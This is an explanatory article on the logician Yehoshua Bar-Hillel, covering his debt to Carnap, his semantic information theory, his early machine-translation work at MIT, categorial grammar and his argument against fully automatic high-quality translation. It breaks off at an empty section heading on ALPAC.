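# Yehoshua Bar-Hillel: logician, machine-translation pioneer and philosopher of language

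## Who was Bar-Hillel, and what did he learn from Carnap?

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1915–1975) was an Israeli philosopher, logician and linguist who spent most of his career at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In 1951 he took up the first full-time post in machine translation (MT), the use of computers to translate between human languages. By the end of the decade he was arguing that computers would always need human help to translate well. Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, wrote that every student of MT knows his name, and credited him with the field's first sober assessments at a time of general enthusiasm. The entry *Bar-Hillel, Y* describes him as a founder of pragmatics, the study of how people use language, and the developer of categorial grammar, which finds the structure of a sentence by giving each word a category.

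Much of this work started from that of Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher and a leader of logical empiricism. Logical empiricists held that knowledge of the world comes through the senses, and that philosophers should use modern logic to clarify the language of science.

### Education and two wars

Bar-Hillel was born Oscar Westreich in Vienna and grew up in Berlin. In 1933 he emigrated to Palestine with a Zionist youth movement. After some time on a kibbutz, he enrolled at the Hebrew University to study chemistry. He could not stand the smell of the laboratories and moved to philosophy and mathematics, according to Giladi's *Jerusalem Divided*, a history of the university's philosophy department drawn largely from its archives. He won the philosophy prize in his first year.

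Before classes began, Bar-Hillel had found the first three volumes of *Erkenntnis*, the journal that Carnap edited with Hans Reichenbach. Looking back in 1964, he called them a "revelation" and said that his future "was clear". He had never met "such an unrelenting stride toward clarity and testability in matters philosophical" as in Carnap's articles there.

Two teachers encouraged him. The mathematician Abraham Fraenkel, one of the makers of modern set theory, gave a seminar in 1936/37 on Carnap's *Logical Syntax of Language*, and Bar-Hillel later described the seminar as the crucial experience of his student years. He and Fraenkel eventually wrote a book on set theory together. The philosopher Samuel Hugo Bergmann supervised his master's thesis on logical antinomies, the contradictions that seemingly sound reasoning can produce, as with the sentence "This sentence is false". Bergmann also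 supervised his doctoral thesis, "Theory of Syntactic Categories".

Sources disagree about the date of that doctorate. Kasher (1976), in *Language in Focus*, the memorial volume for Bar-Hillel, gives 1949; elsewhere the date is given as 1945, with Fraenkel as supervisor. Giladi says Bar-Hillel began writing the thesis when he joined the British Army in 1942 and could finish it only after the Second World War, before he enlisted again in 1948, in the Israeli army. Most of this would fit if he completed the thesis between 1945 and 1948 and received the degree in 1949, so 1949 is the safer date for the doctorate. In the 1948 war he led an infantry unit in the fighting for Jerusalem and lost an eye to a grenade.

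### What *Logical Syntax* offered

Scholars of language commonly distinguish syntax, semantics and pragmatics. Syntax concerns how expressions combine. For example, "The door is open" is an English sentence, but "open the is door" is not. Semantics concerns what expressions mean, such as what must be the case for "The door is open" to be true. Pragmatics covers the speaker and the occasion, including which door she has in mind and whether she is reporting a fact or asking somebody to close it.

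In *Logical Syntax* (published in German in 1934 and in English in 1937), Carnap tried to do the whole of logic at the first of these levels. He called a theory of a language formal when it refers "simply and solely to the kinds and order of the symbols" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Syntax of Language*). A language is fixed by formation rules, which determine which strings of symbols count as sentences, and transformation rules, which determine which sentences follow from which. For example, a formation rule might be that if *p* and *q* are sentences, "*p* and *q*" is a sentence too. A transformation rule might allow *p* to be derived from "*p* and *q*". Someone could apply both rules correctly without knowing what *p* means.

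Carnap also strictly separated the language under study, the object language, from the metalanguage in which he described it, and he criticized earlier authors for confusing the two. He used Kurt Gödel's technique of coding statements about symbols as statements about numbers, which let him state much of the syntax of his simpler sample language in that language itself.

Carnap described two sample languages. One allowed only the cautious, step-by-step methods that some philosophers of mathematics accept, and the other was strong enough for much of classical mathematics. He called neither correct. In his view, people could build whichever language suited their purpose, provided they stated its rules, and no fact would settle the dispute between the cautious philosophers and their opponents.

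Bar-Hillel saw early that this tolerance weakened Carnap's case against metaphysics. In a 1931 essay, Carnap had argued that logical analysis exposes metaphysics as meaningless. His best-known example was Martin Heidegger's "the Nothing nothings", which treats "nothing" as a noun that can serve as the subject of a sentence. But the argument needs a single correct syntax for Heidegger to violate, and *Logical Syntax* denied that there is one. According to Giladi, Bar-Hillel conceded in a 1939 article for the Hebrew literary journal *Moznaim* that the hope of a direct proof against metaphysics had failed, though he still dismissed Heidegger's work as "altogether vacuous verbiage". That left philosophers with the more modest task of constructing a good language for science.

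So Bar-Hillel took from the book a technique and the habit of treating a language as something that rules can specify completely. Carnap had applied the technique to languages he had designed. How far it would work for Hebrew, English or German was an open question, close to what Bar-Hillel wanted to discuss when he finally met Carnap.

### Chicago, 1950–51

Bar-Hillel and Carnap corresponded during the 1940s. They first met in the autumn of 1950, when Bar-Hillel came on a research fellowship to the University of Chicago, where Carnap taught. In his diary for that year, *Tagebuch 05. I. 1950*, Carnap noted a visit on the afternoon of 24 October and its topic, logical and grammatical forms. A sentence's logical form can differ from its grammatical form. "Nobody came" has the grammar of "Peter came", but a logician analyses it as the denial that anyone came.

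On 27 February 1951 Bar-Hillel and Carnap talked from half past three until a quarter past six. In the next volume of his diary, *Tagebuch 28. XII. 1950*, Carnap gives the subject as Bar-Hillel's plan of definitions and axioms for concepts relating to indexical language. Indexical expressions are words such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. They are awkward for anyone trained on *Logical Syntax*, because "I am hungry" consists of the same symbols in the same order whoever says it, yet its truth may depend on the speaker. Carnap recorded the topics but no opinions, so the diary does not show who influenced whom, but it does show that Bar-Hillel had a plan for indexicals three years before he published his paper on them.

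In the spring of 1951 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered Bar-Hillel a research post, and he left Chicago. He remained attached to Carnap and contributed the essay on *Logical Syntax* to *Rudolf Carnap*, a volume in the Library of Living Philosophers. He also introduced Carnap's notes on semantics when they were published after Carnap's death. Bar-Hillel said that he and others had long tried to persuade Carnap to publish them himself.

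Their main joint work was a theory of information. Carnap wrote in his diary (*Tagebuch 20. XII. 1951*) on 2 March 1952 that he had been working on Bar-Hillel's manuscript "Information". The wording suggests that Bar-Hillel wrote at least the draft, though most of the technical apparatus came from Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). MIT issued the full report in October 1952, and a short version appeared in a philosophy journal in 1953.

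### A measure of what a sentence rules out

The American mathematician Claude Shannon founded the mathematical theory of communication in 1948. His measure applies to signals and depends on how rare they are. A message that a source sends with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, whatever it means. Shannon himself called the meaning of messages irrelevant to the engineering problem. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) accepted that restriction but complained that people kept forgetting it and drawing conclusions about meaning from a theory that left meaning out. They set out to supply a separate measure for the content of sentences.

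Suppose a harbour office wires "The ship has arrived" every day. On Shannon's measure, the message carries almost no information, because the receiver could have predicted it. The semantic measure depends instead on which possible states of the world the sentence excludes, regardless of how often it is sent.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel made "possible states" exact by using a very small language, with a finite number of names and of simple properties. Their running example is a census that records only whether each of three inhabitants is male or female, and young or old. These six yes-or-no questions give 2⁶ = 64 complete descriptions of the community. The sentence "the first is male and young, and the second is female and young" is true in four of them, and its content is the set of sixty that it excludes.

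An amount of information is then a number attached to this content. Let m(s) be the share of the possibilities in which a sentence s is true. The report has two measures:

- cont(s) = 1 − m(s)
- inf(s) = −log₂ m(s)

Let A be "the first inhabitant is male" and B "the second inhabitant is young". A and B are independent, so there are four equally likely cases: both true, only A true, only B true, neither true.

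| Sentence | True in | m | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 4 cases | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 of 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| A or B | 3 of 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | about 0.42 |
| A or not A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and not A | 0 of 4 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel used two measures, cont and inf, because they found that ordinary intuitions about amounts of information contradict one another. Someone who learns a series of independent facts, each with a probability of 1/2, gains 1/2 from the first, 1/4 from the second and 1/8 from the third when information is measured by cont. It seems odd that the third fact should be worth less merely because it comes third, and by inf each fact is worth exactly one bit. But inf violates another intuition, that two sentences together can never carry more information than the sum of what they carry separately.

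Their example has 64 possible kinds of thing. One sentence places an object among the first 32 kinds, and another places it either in kind 1 or among the last 31. Each sentence carries one bit, but together they leave only kind 1, which carries six bits rather than two. The result stops looking absurd once one sees that two vague sentences have combined into a completely specific one. The two men concluded that "amount of information" covers at least two notions and kept a measure for each.

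The quantity m(s) also depends on how the 64 descriptions are weighted, and the weights need not be equal. Equal weights simplify the arithmetic but make it impossible to learn from experience. After meeting fifty men in a row, one would have no more reason than before to expect the next person to be a man. For scientific purposes, the report therefore requires weights under which one instance of a property makes the next more probable. The choice of weights does not affect the table above, since A and B concern different properties. If B were "the second inhabitant is male", the conjunction would carry less than two bits under these weights, because the first man would make the second slightly more probable. As measured by inf, the information that a hypothesis adds to the evidence is exactly −log₂ of the degree to which the evidence confirms it in Carnap's inductive logic.

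The theory assumes an ideal receiver who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics. On either measure, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information because it is true in every possible state, though many people would learn something from it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and compared their theory to that of ideal gases, which is useful in physics although no actual gas is ideal. They left what a sender meant to convey and what a receiver actually gathered to pragmatics, as later work. They also acknowledged that the theory's language cannot express a length or a mass, and so falls well short of what a science needs. It is even further from English, for which nobody has a list of the possibilities to count.

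The most common objection concerns the last row of the table. A contradiction is true in no possible state, so it excludes every state and scores the maximum on both measures, yet nobody learns anything from being told that a man is both in the room and not in it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel anticipated this objection and replied that a contradiction "is too informative to be true." Information in their sense does not imply truth, and a false sentence that excludes a great deal is highly informative.

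The reply is consistent and follows from their first condition, that one sentence's information includes another's exactly when the first sentence logically implies the second. In standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so its information must include that of every other sentence. Anyone who wants contradictions to carry zero information must give up that condition.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi did so in 2004 in his theory of strongly semantic information, under which false content does not count as information. He places each sentence on a scale according to how it fits the actual situation: −1 for a contradiction, 0 for a perfectly accurate and precise description, and +1 for a tautology such as "A or not A". Its informativeness is 1 minus the square of that number, so contradictions and tautologies both score zero. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by being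 informed. However, one must know the facts to calculate how informative a sentence is, whereas Carnap and Bar-Hillel needed only the language and a set of weights.

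## What did he do at MIT between 1951 and 1953?

Bar-Hillel left Chicago for a job at MIT that existed because of Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation. Weaver had run the US government's applied mathematics panel during the Second World War, so he knew about the new electronic computers and the codebreakers' successes. In 1947 he wrote to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, to ask whether a computer might translate. He suggested that a Russian article was really an English one "coded in some strange symbols". Wiener thought the idea premature, but Weaver persisted, and in July 1949 he sent a twelve-page memorandum to some thirty acquaintances.

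In *Translation* (1949), Weaver made four suggestions. The first concerned words with several meanings, such as "fast", which can mean "rapid" or "motionless". A few words on either side will usually show which is meant, and Weaver wanted to know how many are needed. The second rested on a theorem that a suitably built computer can draw any valid conclusion from a finite set of premises. Weaver inferred that translation should be solvable to the extent that language is logical. The third was to treat translation as codebreaking. The fourth was to look for a structure common to all languages and translate through it.

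The codebreaking idea came with a story about a mathematician who enciphered a Turkish message of about a hundred words. A colleague who knew no Turkish recovered the original text, but he could not read it and thought he had failed. In *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, a short history of the document, Hutchins (1999) says that researchers soon saw this confusion between deciphering and translating. They found the suggestion about neighbouring words more useful.

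### The post

By January 1951, Loomis (1951) had written Weaver a memo, *Mechanical Translation*, listing the "men who are actually doing something" about machine translation. Later that year, Bar-Hillel became a research associate at MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, with Rockefeller funding.

Histories often call him the first full-time researcher in MT. Hutchins, in *Looking back to 1952*, agrees that this was the first full-time post in the field, but adds that Bar-Hillel later stressed that MIT had hired him to review the prospects and make recommendations, not as a researcher. Bar Hillel (1959), in *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, claimed only that in June 1952 he was probably the one person in the world who spent more than half his time on MT. He estimated that the whole field then amounted to little more than three full-time workers and ten thousand dollars a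 year. "More than half" seems about right, since he was also writing the report on semantic information with Carnap. He did do research at MIT, however, and his survey of the field listed his own work on accurate translation beside that of the other groups. It is therefore safer to say that he held the first full-time post in MT than that he was its first full-time researcher.

He had a philosophical reason for taking it. He told the conference he organized in 1952 that he had started by asking how far one can study language without considering meaning. Carnap had shown what was possible for languages he had designed himself. The structural linguists, who described languages by the forms and arrangement of their elements, believed they could do the same for natural languages. A computer of the time could match, copy and count symbols but could not understand them, so it could be used to test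 that belief. In *Some Linguistic Problems Connected with Machine Translation* (1953), Bar-Hillel called MT an *experimentum crucis*, a decisive experiment, for the linguists' thesis, because the machine would stop at any step that depended on understanding the text. Even a failure would therefore be instructive, which may be why his low expectations of full automation never put him off the subject.

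### The survey

In 1951 Bar-Hillel visited the few American groups working on machine translation, and early in 1952 he began to circulate the first general account of the field, *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951). The journal issue is dated 1951 but appeared in 1953. He already thought fully automatic translation was possible only "at the price of inaccuracy", because nobody knew how to make a machine choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word.

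He saw two ways a machine might choose between possible readings. It might store how often every sequence of two, three or more words occurs in the foreign language, and pick the most likely reading. But no linguist had such figures. German has more than a million words, and he guessed that the pairs alone would run into the billions. Alternatively, the machine might have a "learning" organ, but engineers had barely begun to build one. He concluded that accurate, fully automatic translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future. He based this judgement on the means available in 1951. In 1960 he went further and argued against the whole aim.

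He worried that other people had drawn the same conclusion and lost interest. He thought useful work remained if one gave up either accuracy or full automation. A rough automatic translation might do for scanning newspapers and propaganda, but scientific papers needed accuracy, so a human would have to help.

People who knew both languages were scarce, so Bar-Hillel wanted helpers who needed only one. A pre-editor would know the foreign language and prepare the text before it went into the machine. Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington, had worked out how this might be done. The German word *Hahn* can mean a cock, the hammer of a gun or a tap. A German-speaking pre-editor would see a list of the three senses in German and mark the right one with a number. A post-editor would know only the language of the translation and would choose among the alternatives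 the machine printed. Bar-Hillel also considered employing a bilingual expert only for the difficult parts that remained. He suggested that a chemist who knew Russian might, with monolingual assistants, get through fifty papers in the time he then spent on one.

He thought the post-editor was the most promising of these helpers, though the number of possible translations seemed hopelessly large. If a German sentence has 25 words and the dictionary gives just two English renderings for each, there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible English sentences. Reifler had turned to pre-editing because he despaired of anyone finding the right one among so many.

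Bar-Hillel answered that nobody has to search through whole sentences. If the machine prints the renderings of each word in a column, the post-editor makes 25 small choices, which are easy as long as nearby context settles each one. He found support in Abraham Kaplan's study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Kaplan had followed up Weaver's question about context and found that two words on either side reduce a word's ambiguity, on average, almost as much as possible. Bar-Hillel suspected that usually just one of the four words resolves the ambiguity.

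He illustrated this in his article *Machine Translation* (1953) with the output of an imaginary German-English dictionary for a sentence about microscopes. One column lists "different", "differing", "unlike", "various" and "deceased" as possible translations of *verschieden*. The next lists "property", "quality", "attribute" and so on. A glance at the second column is enough to rule out "deceased". The sentence allows about 50,000 combinations even ignoring the prepositions, but he expected most readers to come close to the right one.

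For the survey, Bar-Hillel had made up the machine's output by hand. He assumed that the machine had already removed the grammatical ambiguities and put the words into English order, but no such machine existed. He wrote that he had shown "experimentally" that the post-editor's task was easy, but he did not report the number of readers or an error rate, and in 1953 he described the test as a small one. He also admitted that the method might fail on the sentences of sixty or seventy words common in German scientific writing.

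Bar-Hillel was more cautious than his colleagues about relying on a small dictionary. A dictionary of 10,000 well-chosen words would cover over 90 per cent of an average German text, and many people supposed that an intelligent editor could guess the rest. Bar-Hillel replied that the missing words would be the rare ones, and so the least predictable and the most "loaded with information". His argument reflects Shannon's measure of information, in which less predictable words carry more information. A reader can fill in a missing "the", but the missing name of a chemical may be the point of the whole article.

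### The conference of June 1952

Bar-Hillel next brought nearly everyone in the field together at MIT, from 17 to 20 June 1952. Hutchins, in *The first MT conference, 1952* (1992), counts eighteen participants. They included Reifler; Victor Oswald and William Bull, who taught German and Spanish in Los Angeles; Andrew Booth, a computer builder from London; and Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had organized the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. RAND, IBM and the Department of Defense each sent someone, and Victor Yngve, a physics student from Chicago, joined the discussions.

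In his opening address, *Mechanical Translation* (1952), Bar-Hillel asked the audience to imagine translating between two languages they did not know, without being allowed to understand the text. They would need instructions for splitting each foreign word into stem and endings, a dictionary of stems, and instructions for reassembling the result in the grammar of the second language. Nobody had written either set of instructions for any language. Even with all three, the translator would end up with many versions of each sentence, without having settled on one.

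A single correct output without human help was therefore "practically excluded", even for scientific texts, and MT meant "no more than mechanical aids to translation". He still wanted research to continue, even if no partnership of machine and editor could yet compete with a human translator, because he expected machines to get cheaper and people more expensive.

The engineers and linguists were more optimistic. Reynolds (1954), an IBM engineer who attended, reports in *The Conference on Mechanical Translation* that specialists in each discipline explained the difficulties in their own part of the problem. He says they then agreed that adequate translations were near, provided that the other specialists did their work.

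In the same address, Bar-Hillel said "the decisive point" was that the post-editor need not understand the source language. Hutchins considers this mistaken. He writes that experience has shown that good post-editing requires someone who can check the author's meaning in the original. He excuses Bar-Hillel because no system was yet producing output.

But Bar-Hillel had nearly raised the objection himself, in the discussion of his conference paper *The Treatment of "idioms" by a Translating Machine* (1952). He defined an idiom there as an expression for which a given dictionary and set of rules yield no satisfactory translation. By that definition no machine can translate an idiom, and the people who write the dictionary and rules have to make sure none are left.

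His example was *Es gibt einen Unterschied*, "There is a difference", which translates word for word as "It gives a difference". One could add "there" as a translation of *es* and "is" as a translation of *gibt*. He said this worked "too well", because *sie gibt eine Puppe*, "she gives a doll", could then also come out as "she is a doll". A better method was a separate dictionary of phrases with an entry for *es gibt*, though nobody knew how large it would have to be. Or one could leave the output alone and tell the post-editor that "it gives" sometimes stands for "there is".

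Bull guessed that ten thousand idioms would cover 98 per cent of cases, and was willing to leave the rest uncovered. Bar-Hillel worried that some literal translations of the missing idioms "will make sense but the wrong sense", and that the post-editor would not be able to detect this. He was not worried about translations that came out as gibberish.

That remark is hard to reconcile with his "decisive point". A post-editor who reads no German can repair nonsense but cannot detect a mistake that reads smoothly. Hutchins reports that the danger has proved smaller in practice than feared. But if the post-editors in question could read the original, as he recommends, their experience does not support Bar-Hillel's case.

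### From operational syntax to categorial grammar

All these schemes assumed that the machine could work out the grammar of a foreign sentence. For this Bar-Hillel wanted what he called an operational syntax, a fixed sequence of instructions that leads from a string of words to its structure. He explained the idea with an analogy from chemistry, his first subject at university. A student who knew every property of every substance would still not know how to analyse an unknown mixture in a test tube. Somebody has to tell him what to do first, and what to do next depending on the result. Linguists, he complained, had described languages in great detail and never written the second kind of book. (The term was easy to misread. According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, a report on one of his articles, he wanted German authors to write in an operational syntax so as not to perplex the machine.)

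C. V. Pollard of the University of Texas had already taught his students to translate German by applying eleven rules in a set order, starting with a count of the commas. But his students could rely on their understanding of the text whenever a rule left something open. Oswald and his colleague Stuart Fletcher had sorted German words into about 92 numbered categories, with many instructions for combining them, often with exceptions introduced by "unless". In a second conference paper, *Operational Grammar* (1952), Bar-Hillel proposed to get rid of many, perhaps all, of those instructions by renaming the categories so that each name would show what a word in that category can combine with.

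He credited the approach mainly to the Polish logician Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz, who had published it in 1935. In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (1962), Bar-Hillel recalled that he came across Ajdukiewicz's work in 1937, while writing his master's thesis. He returned to syntactic categories in his doctoral thesis and in a 1950 article. But he did not see that Ajdukiewicz's categories would let a machine do the parsing until 1951, when he had read the American linguist Zellig Harris and was working on MT. In 1953 he published his version, an early form of what linguists now call categorial grammar, in the journal *Language* as "A Quasi-Arithmetical Notation for Syntactic Description".

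The notation has two basic categories, *n* for names and anything that behaves like a name, and *s* for sentences. Every other category is a kind of fraction. The result stands before the stroke and the missing parts after it, in round brackets if they belong on the left and in square brackets if they belong on the right:

- "lied" is s/(n): with a name on its left it makes a sentence.
- "thought" can be s/(n)[n], which needs a name on each side, as in "John thought nothing".
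- "that" can be n/[s]: with a sentence on its right it makes a name-like phrase, "that Paul lied".

The machine looks up the categories of each word and cancels neighbouring categories, much as 3 cancels in (5/3) × 3 = 5. If a single *s* is left, the string is a sentence. Bar-Hillel's example was "John thought that Paul lied".

| Step | Categories left | What has cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Start | n, s/(n)[n], n/[s], n, s/(n) | nothing yet |
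| 1 | n, s/(n)[n], n/[s], s | "Paul lied" makes a sentence |
| 2 | n, s/(n)[n], n | "that Paul lied" makes a name-like phrase |
| 3 | s | the whole string makes a sentence |

The machine has to try every combination of the categories listed for each word. Bar-Hillel's word list gave four for "thought", which can also be a noun, and three for "that", making twelve combinations. Ten of these do not reduce to *s*. The two that do are the one in the table and one in which "that" is n/[n], as in "that man", and "thought" is s/(n)[s], which takes a sentence on its right. In the second, "that Paul" cancels to *n* and "that Paul lied" to *s*, so the sentence means that John believed that particular Paul had lied. The notation does not show which reading the writer meant, so Bar-Hillel would have had the machine print both and let the post-editor choose.

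So the procedure finds the possible structures of a sentence, and its phrases along the way, without using meaning. Bar-Hillel had come to MT looking for this kind of result. But much of the work now lay in compiling the word list. For English it would need about a million and a half entries, and whoever compiled it would have to foresee every construction in which each word might occur. The method also assumes that every sentence divides into adjacent parts.

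According to Reynolds, the idea was completely new to the linguists at the conference, and the engineers saw at once how easily they could program it. The linguists disagreed about Bar-Hillel's claim that a good linguist with a few assistants could write a provisional operational grammar of a well-described language in a year or two. Oswald replied that he had given up his own work on German syntax because the problems multiplied faster than he could handle them. Reifler sided with Bar-Hillel and thought a good linguist with experience of such work could do it fairly quickly. But Bull had spent eight years and about $25,000 on Spanish, and estimated that he had covered 60 per cent of it. Jerome Wiesner, the director of the laboratory, asked whether such percentages meant nonsense some of the time or slight inaccuracy all of the time, but the transcript records no answer.

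Bar-Hillel also asked whether all languages share the same categories. In his 1953 article on linguistic problems he compared this to asking whether the universe is Euclidean, which is partly a question of fact and partly one of convenience. He was willing to impose three categories on every language: sentences, proper names, and expressions that form a sentence with a proper name. In doing so he applied Carnap's principle of tolerance to natural languages such as English and Choctaw. The article also describes a translation problem that no grammar would solve. If a language has no word for "I", a hungry John Doe has to say "John Doe is hungry". A translator who knows that John Doe said "I am hungry" can translate his remark into this language, but the sentence itself has no translation.

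In 1953 Bar-Hillel still thought fully automatic, accurate translation was impossible in the near future, but he was convinced that the field would have "substantial achievements" to show within a decade. He returned to the Hebrew University that year, and in July Wiesner put Yngve in charge of MT research at MIT. According to Hutchins's obituary *Victor H. Yngve*, Yngve rejected operational syntax as too complex for long sentences and too far from traditional grammar. He preferred to hire linguists for basic research, starting with Noam Chomsky in 1955.

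## Why did he argue that machines could not translate well unaided, and was he right?

In October 1958, five years after leaving MIT, Bar-Hillel returned to the United States to survey machine translation research for the US Office of Naval Research. In about five weeks he visited almost every major research group in the country. He briefed government and military agencies on 13 November and delivered a written report in February 1959. He expanded the report into a long article, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), which also covered the Soviet Union.

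In 1952, machine translation research had three workers and $10,000. For 1958, Bar-Hillel estimated the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and $3 million, half of it spent in the United States. A conference in Moscow that May drew 347 people from 79 institutions. Many researchers felt that a working system was close.

Bar-Hillel thought many machine-translation researchers had the wrong goal. He called it fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT), meaning output as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human help. In 1951 he judged this out of reach with the means then available. He later claimed to have "an almost full-fledged demonstration" that it was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

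At Georgetown University, a group under Ariadne Lukjanow claimed that its program could already translate Russian chemistry papers well and fully automatically. The program used some 300 classes of meaning to choose between the senses of a word. Bar-Hillel replied that once the details were public, anyone who took the trouble could find, within a week, a sentence in a Russian chemical text that the program would fail to translate correctly. The group had released only a thirteen-page document. Bar-Hillel did not attend its demonstration, but he heard that the output was far from high quality when the group had not prepared the structure of the sentences beforehand.

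### "The box was in the pen"

The article's short appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), uses a few lines of a story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen," and then we learn that John is very happy.

A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure in which small children play. A translator will almost always need different words for the two, so has to decide which is meant. Anyone who knows English automatically chooses the enclosure in Bar-Hillel's example, but he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make that choice.

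Weaver had argued in 1949 that a machine could determine the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words around it, since a word in the middle of a book is unambiguous to someone who has read the book. Bar-Hillel answered that this holds only for the intelligent readers the author wrote for. They know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen. The story does not mention this, and a longer story probably wouldn't either, because authors leave out what their readers already know. Bar-Hillel had relied on Kaplan's finding about neighbouring words in 1951, but only to show that a human post-editor's choices would be easy.

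He gave a second example against programs that choose a word's sense by looking for related words nearby. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain exactly the same words. In the first sentence, "inkstand" correctly leads the program to choose the writing pen. In the second, it leads the program to the same choice, and the translation is wrong.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually responded to this argument by asking why one could not simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought a rule made up for boxes and pens would be useless for the next example, so the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten,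 and so on without end.

This is the weakest step in his argument. As Bar-Hillel said, people do not store all these facts about chairs. They infer them when they need them, and a machine that could draw inferences would not have to store them either. He granted that one could imagine such a machine and objected only that nobody had seriously proposed how to build one. That was a good reason in 1960 to expect no solution soon, and at one point in the appendix he concludes only that fully automatic high-quality translation is out of the question "for the foreseeable future". His objection does not justify the stronger claims he makes with the words "altogether" and "imaginable".

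The argument also depends on how often such sentences occur, which Bar-Hillel admitted he did not know. He accepted that a whole scientific article might not contain any, but maintained that a machine needed a post-editor as long as they occurred sometimes. However, his standard was the average qualified translator, who, as he acknowledged, makes mistakes too. A machine that misread every sentence of this kind might still make fewer mistakes overall than that translator, and he could not rule this out without knowing how common the sentences were.

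In his 1996 essay on Bar-Hillel, Nirenburg objected that a translation program can manage with an incomplete model of the world. To choose the right meaning of "pen", for instance, it needs only a rough idea of the sizes of a few objects. Bar-Hillel would presumably have answered that the next sentence requires some other fact. The disagreement then becomes a practical one about whether anyone can supply knowledge fast enough to make the failures rare.

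### The last 20 per cent

Bar-Hillel thought his colleagues also underestimated how much work remained on more ordinary ambiguities. A twenty-word Russian sentence may have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three renderings for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain, and the job looks almost finished.

He called this a case of the "80% fallacy", a term he took from a paper by William Bull, the Spanish specialist from the 1952 conference, and two co-authors. Because the easy cases come first, the remaining 20 per cent would take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few per cent would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". He estimated, rather dogmatically by his own admission, that no existing method could leave fewer than five or six seriously ambiguous words in an average twenty-word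 sentence.

Some groups proposed to accept some errors. The machine would print the most frequent translation of each ambiguous word, or use rules that were right about 95 per cent of the time, and so produce a single, smooth text. Bar-Hillel considered this dangerous because the result would be poor work "in a misleading and soothing disguise". Readers would have few cues to warn them of a mistake and might act on it.

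Specialist glossaries carried the same risk. If a Russian word nearly always has one meaning in chemistry, the machine will print that meaning even in the exceptional case, and the post-editor may not notice the error. He had expressed the same worry about idioms in 1952. He preferred clumsy output or several alternatives when the machine could not decide. He thought it should give a single, smooth translation of a sentence only if that translation was about as reliable as a human translator's.

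### What a poor translation costs its readers

In 1960 Bar-Hillel still believed, "somewhat irrational" though he called it, that a commercially viable partnership of machine and post-editor might be only two or three years of concentrated work away. By the time he wrote *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) for the *Times Literary Supplement*, he no longer expected one soon, and he now called complete automation "wholly utopian". He added an example from physics, the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", which leaves open whether the protons are slow too, though a physicist usually knows.

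Bar-Hillel expected the Americans and the Russians to stage public demonstrations of machine translation, and he offered newspaper readers a calculation to protect them against the propaganda. The calculation concerns one page of a Russian scientific article that a hundred scientists want to read.

| | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to translate | 2 hours | about 1 minute |
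| Price | £2 | about £2 |
| Reading time per scientist | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Reading time for all 100 | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Cost of reading | £10 | £20 |

On Bar-Hillel's assumptions, using the machine saves two hours of translating but adds ten hours of reading. Those assumptions favoured the machine, since he supposed that its raw output took twice as long to read as a human translation, while one report estimated four times as long.

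However, this result depends on there being a hundred readers. Each of them loses six minutes, so with fewer than twenty readers the machine saves time overall. At 1962 prices it would still have been more expensive however few the readers, but if the machine's charge fell to almost nothing, it would also be cheaper below twenty readers. The calculation is therefore a good argument against publishing raw output in a journal, but not against giving it to a single scientist who wants to know whether an article is worth translating properly.

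### Learning machines and common sense

Bar-Hillel had little patience with the wider hopes for artificial intelligence. In late November 1958, shortly after his American tour, he attended a symposium at Teddington, near London, where the American computer scientist John McCarthy presented "Programs with Common Sense". McCarthy proposed a program that would store everyday facts as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do. In his example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport, and the program deduces from facts about his desk, home, car and county that he should walk to his car.

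In the printed discussion, Bar-Hillel said that McCarthy's paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which another participant, the statistician I. J. Good, had recently proposed. His serious objection was that the conclusion did not follow from the premises. The man might find it cheaper to call a taxi, or he might cancel his flight. This is close to the argument about the encyclopedia, because no list of facts would cover everything that could matter. McCarthy later spent much of his career on forms of logic that allow for such exceptions. But the paper did propose a way for machines to draw everyday inferences, which Bar-Hillel evidently did not count when he wrote in 1960 that no serious proposal existed.

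Bar-Hillel was less consistent about machines that learn. In the body of the 1960 article, he doubted that a machine unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever translate consistently well. He predicted that the MIT group would have to study learning machines if it kept to its goal of full automation. He also mentioned a time when learning machines might translate by following general guidelines, as human trainees do. But his claim in the appendix about what "no existing or imaginable program" could do excludes this possibility. In 1962 he called speculation about such machines premature at best, and at worst fantasy "at its wildest recklessness".

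### ALPAC and second thoughts

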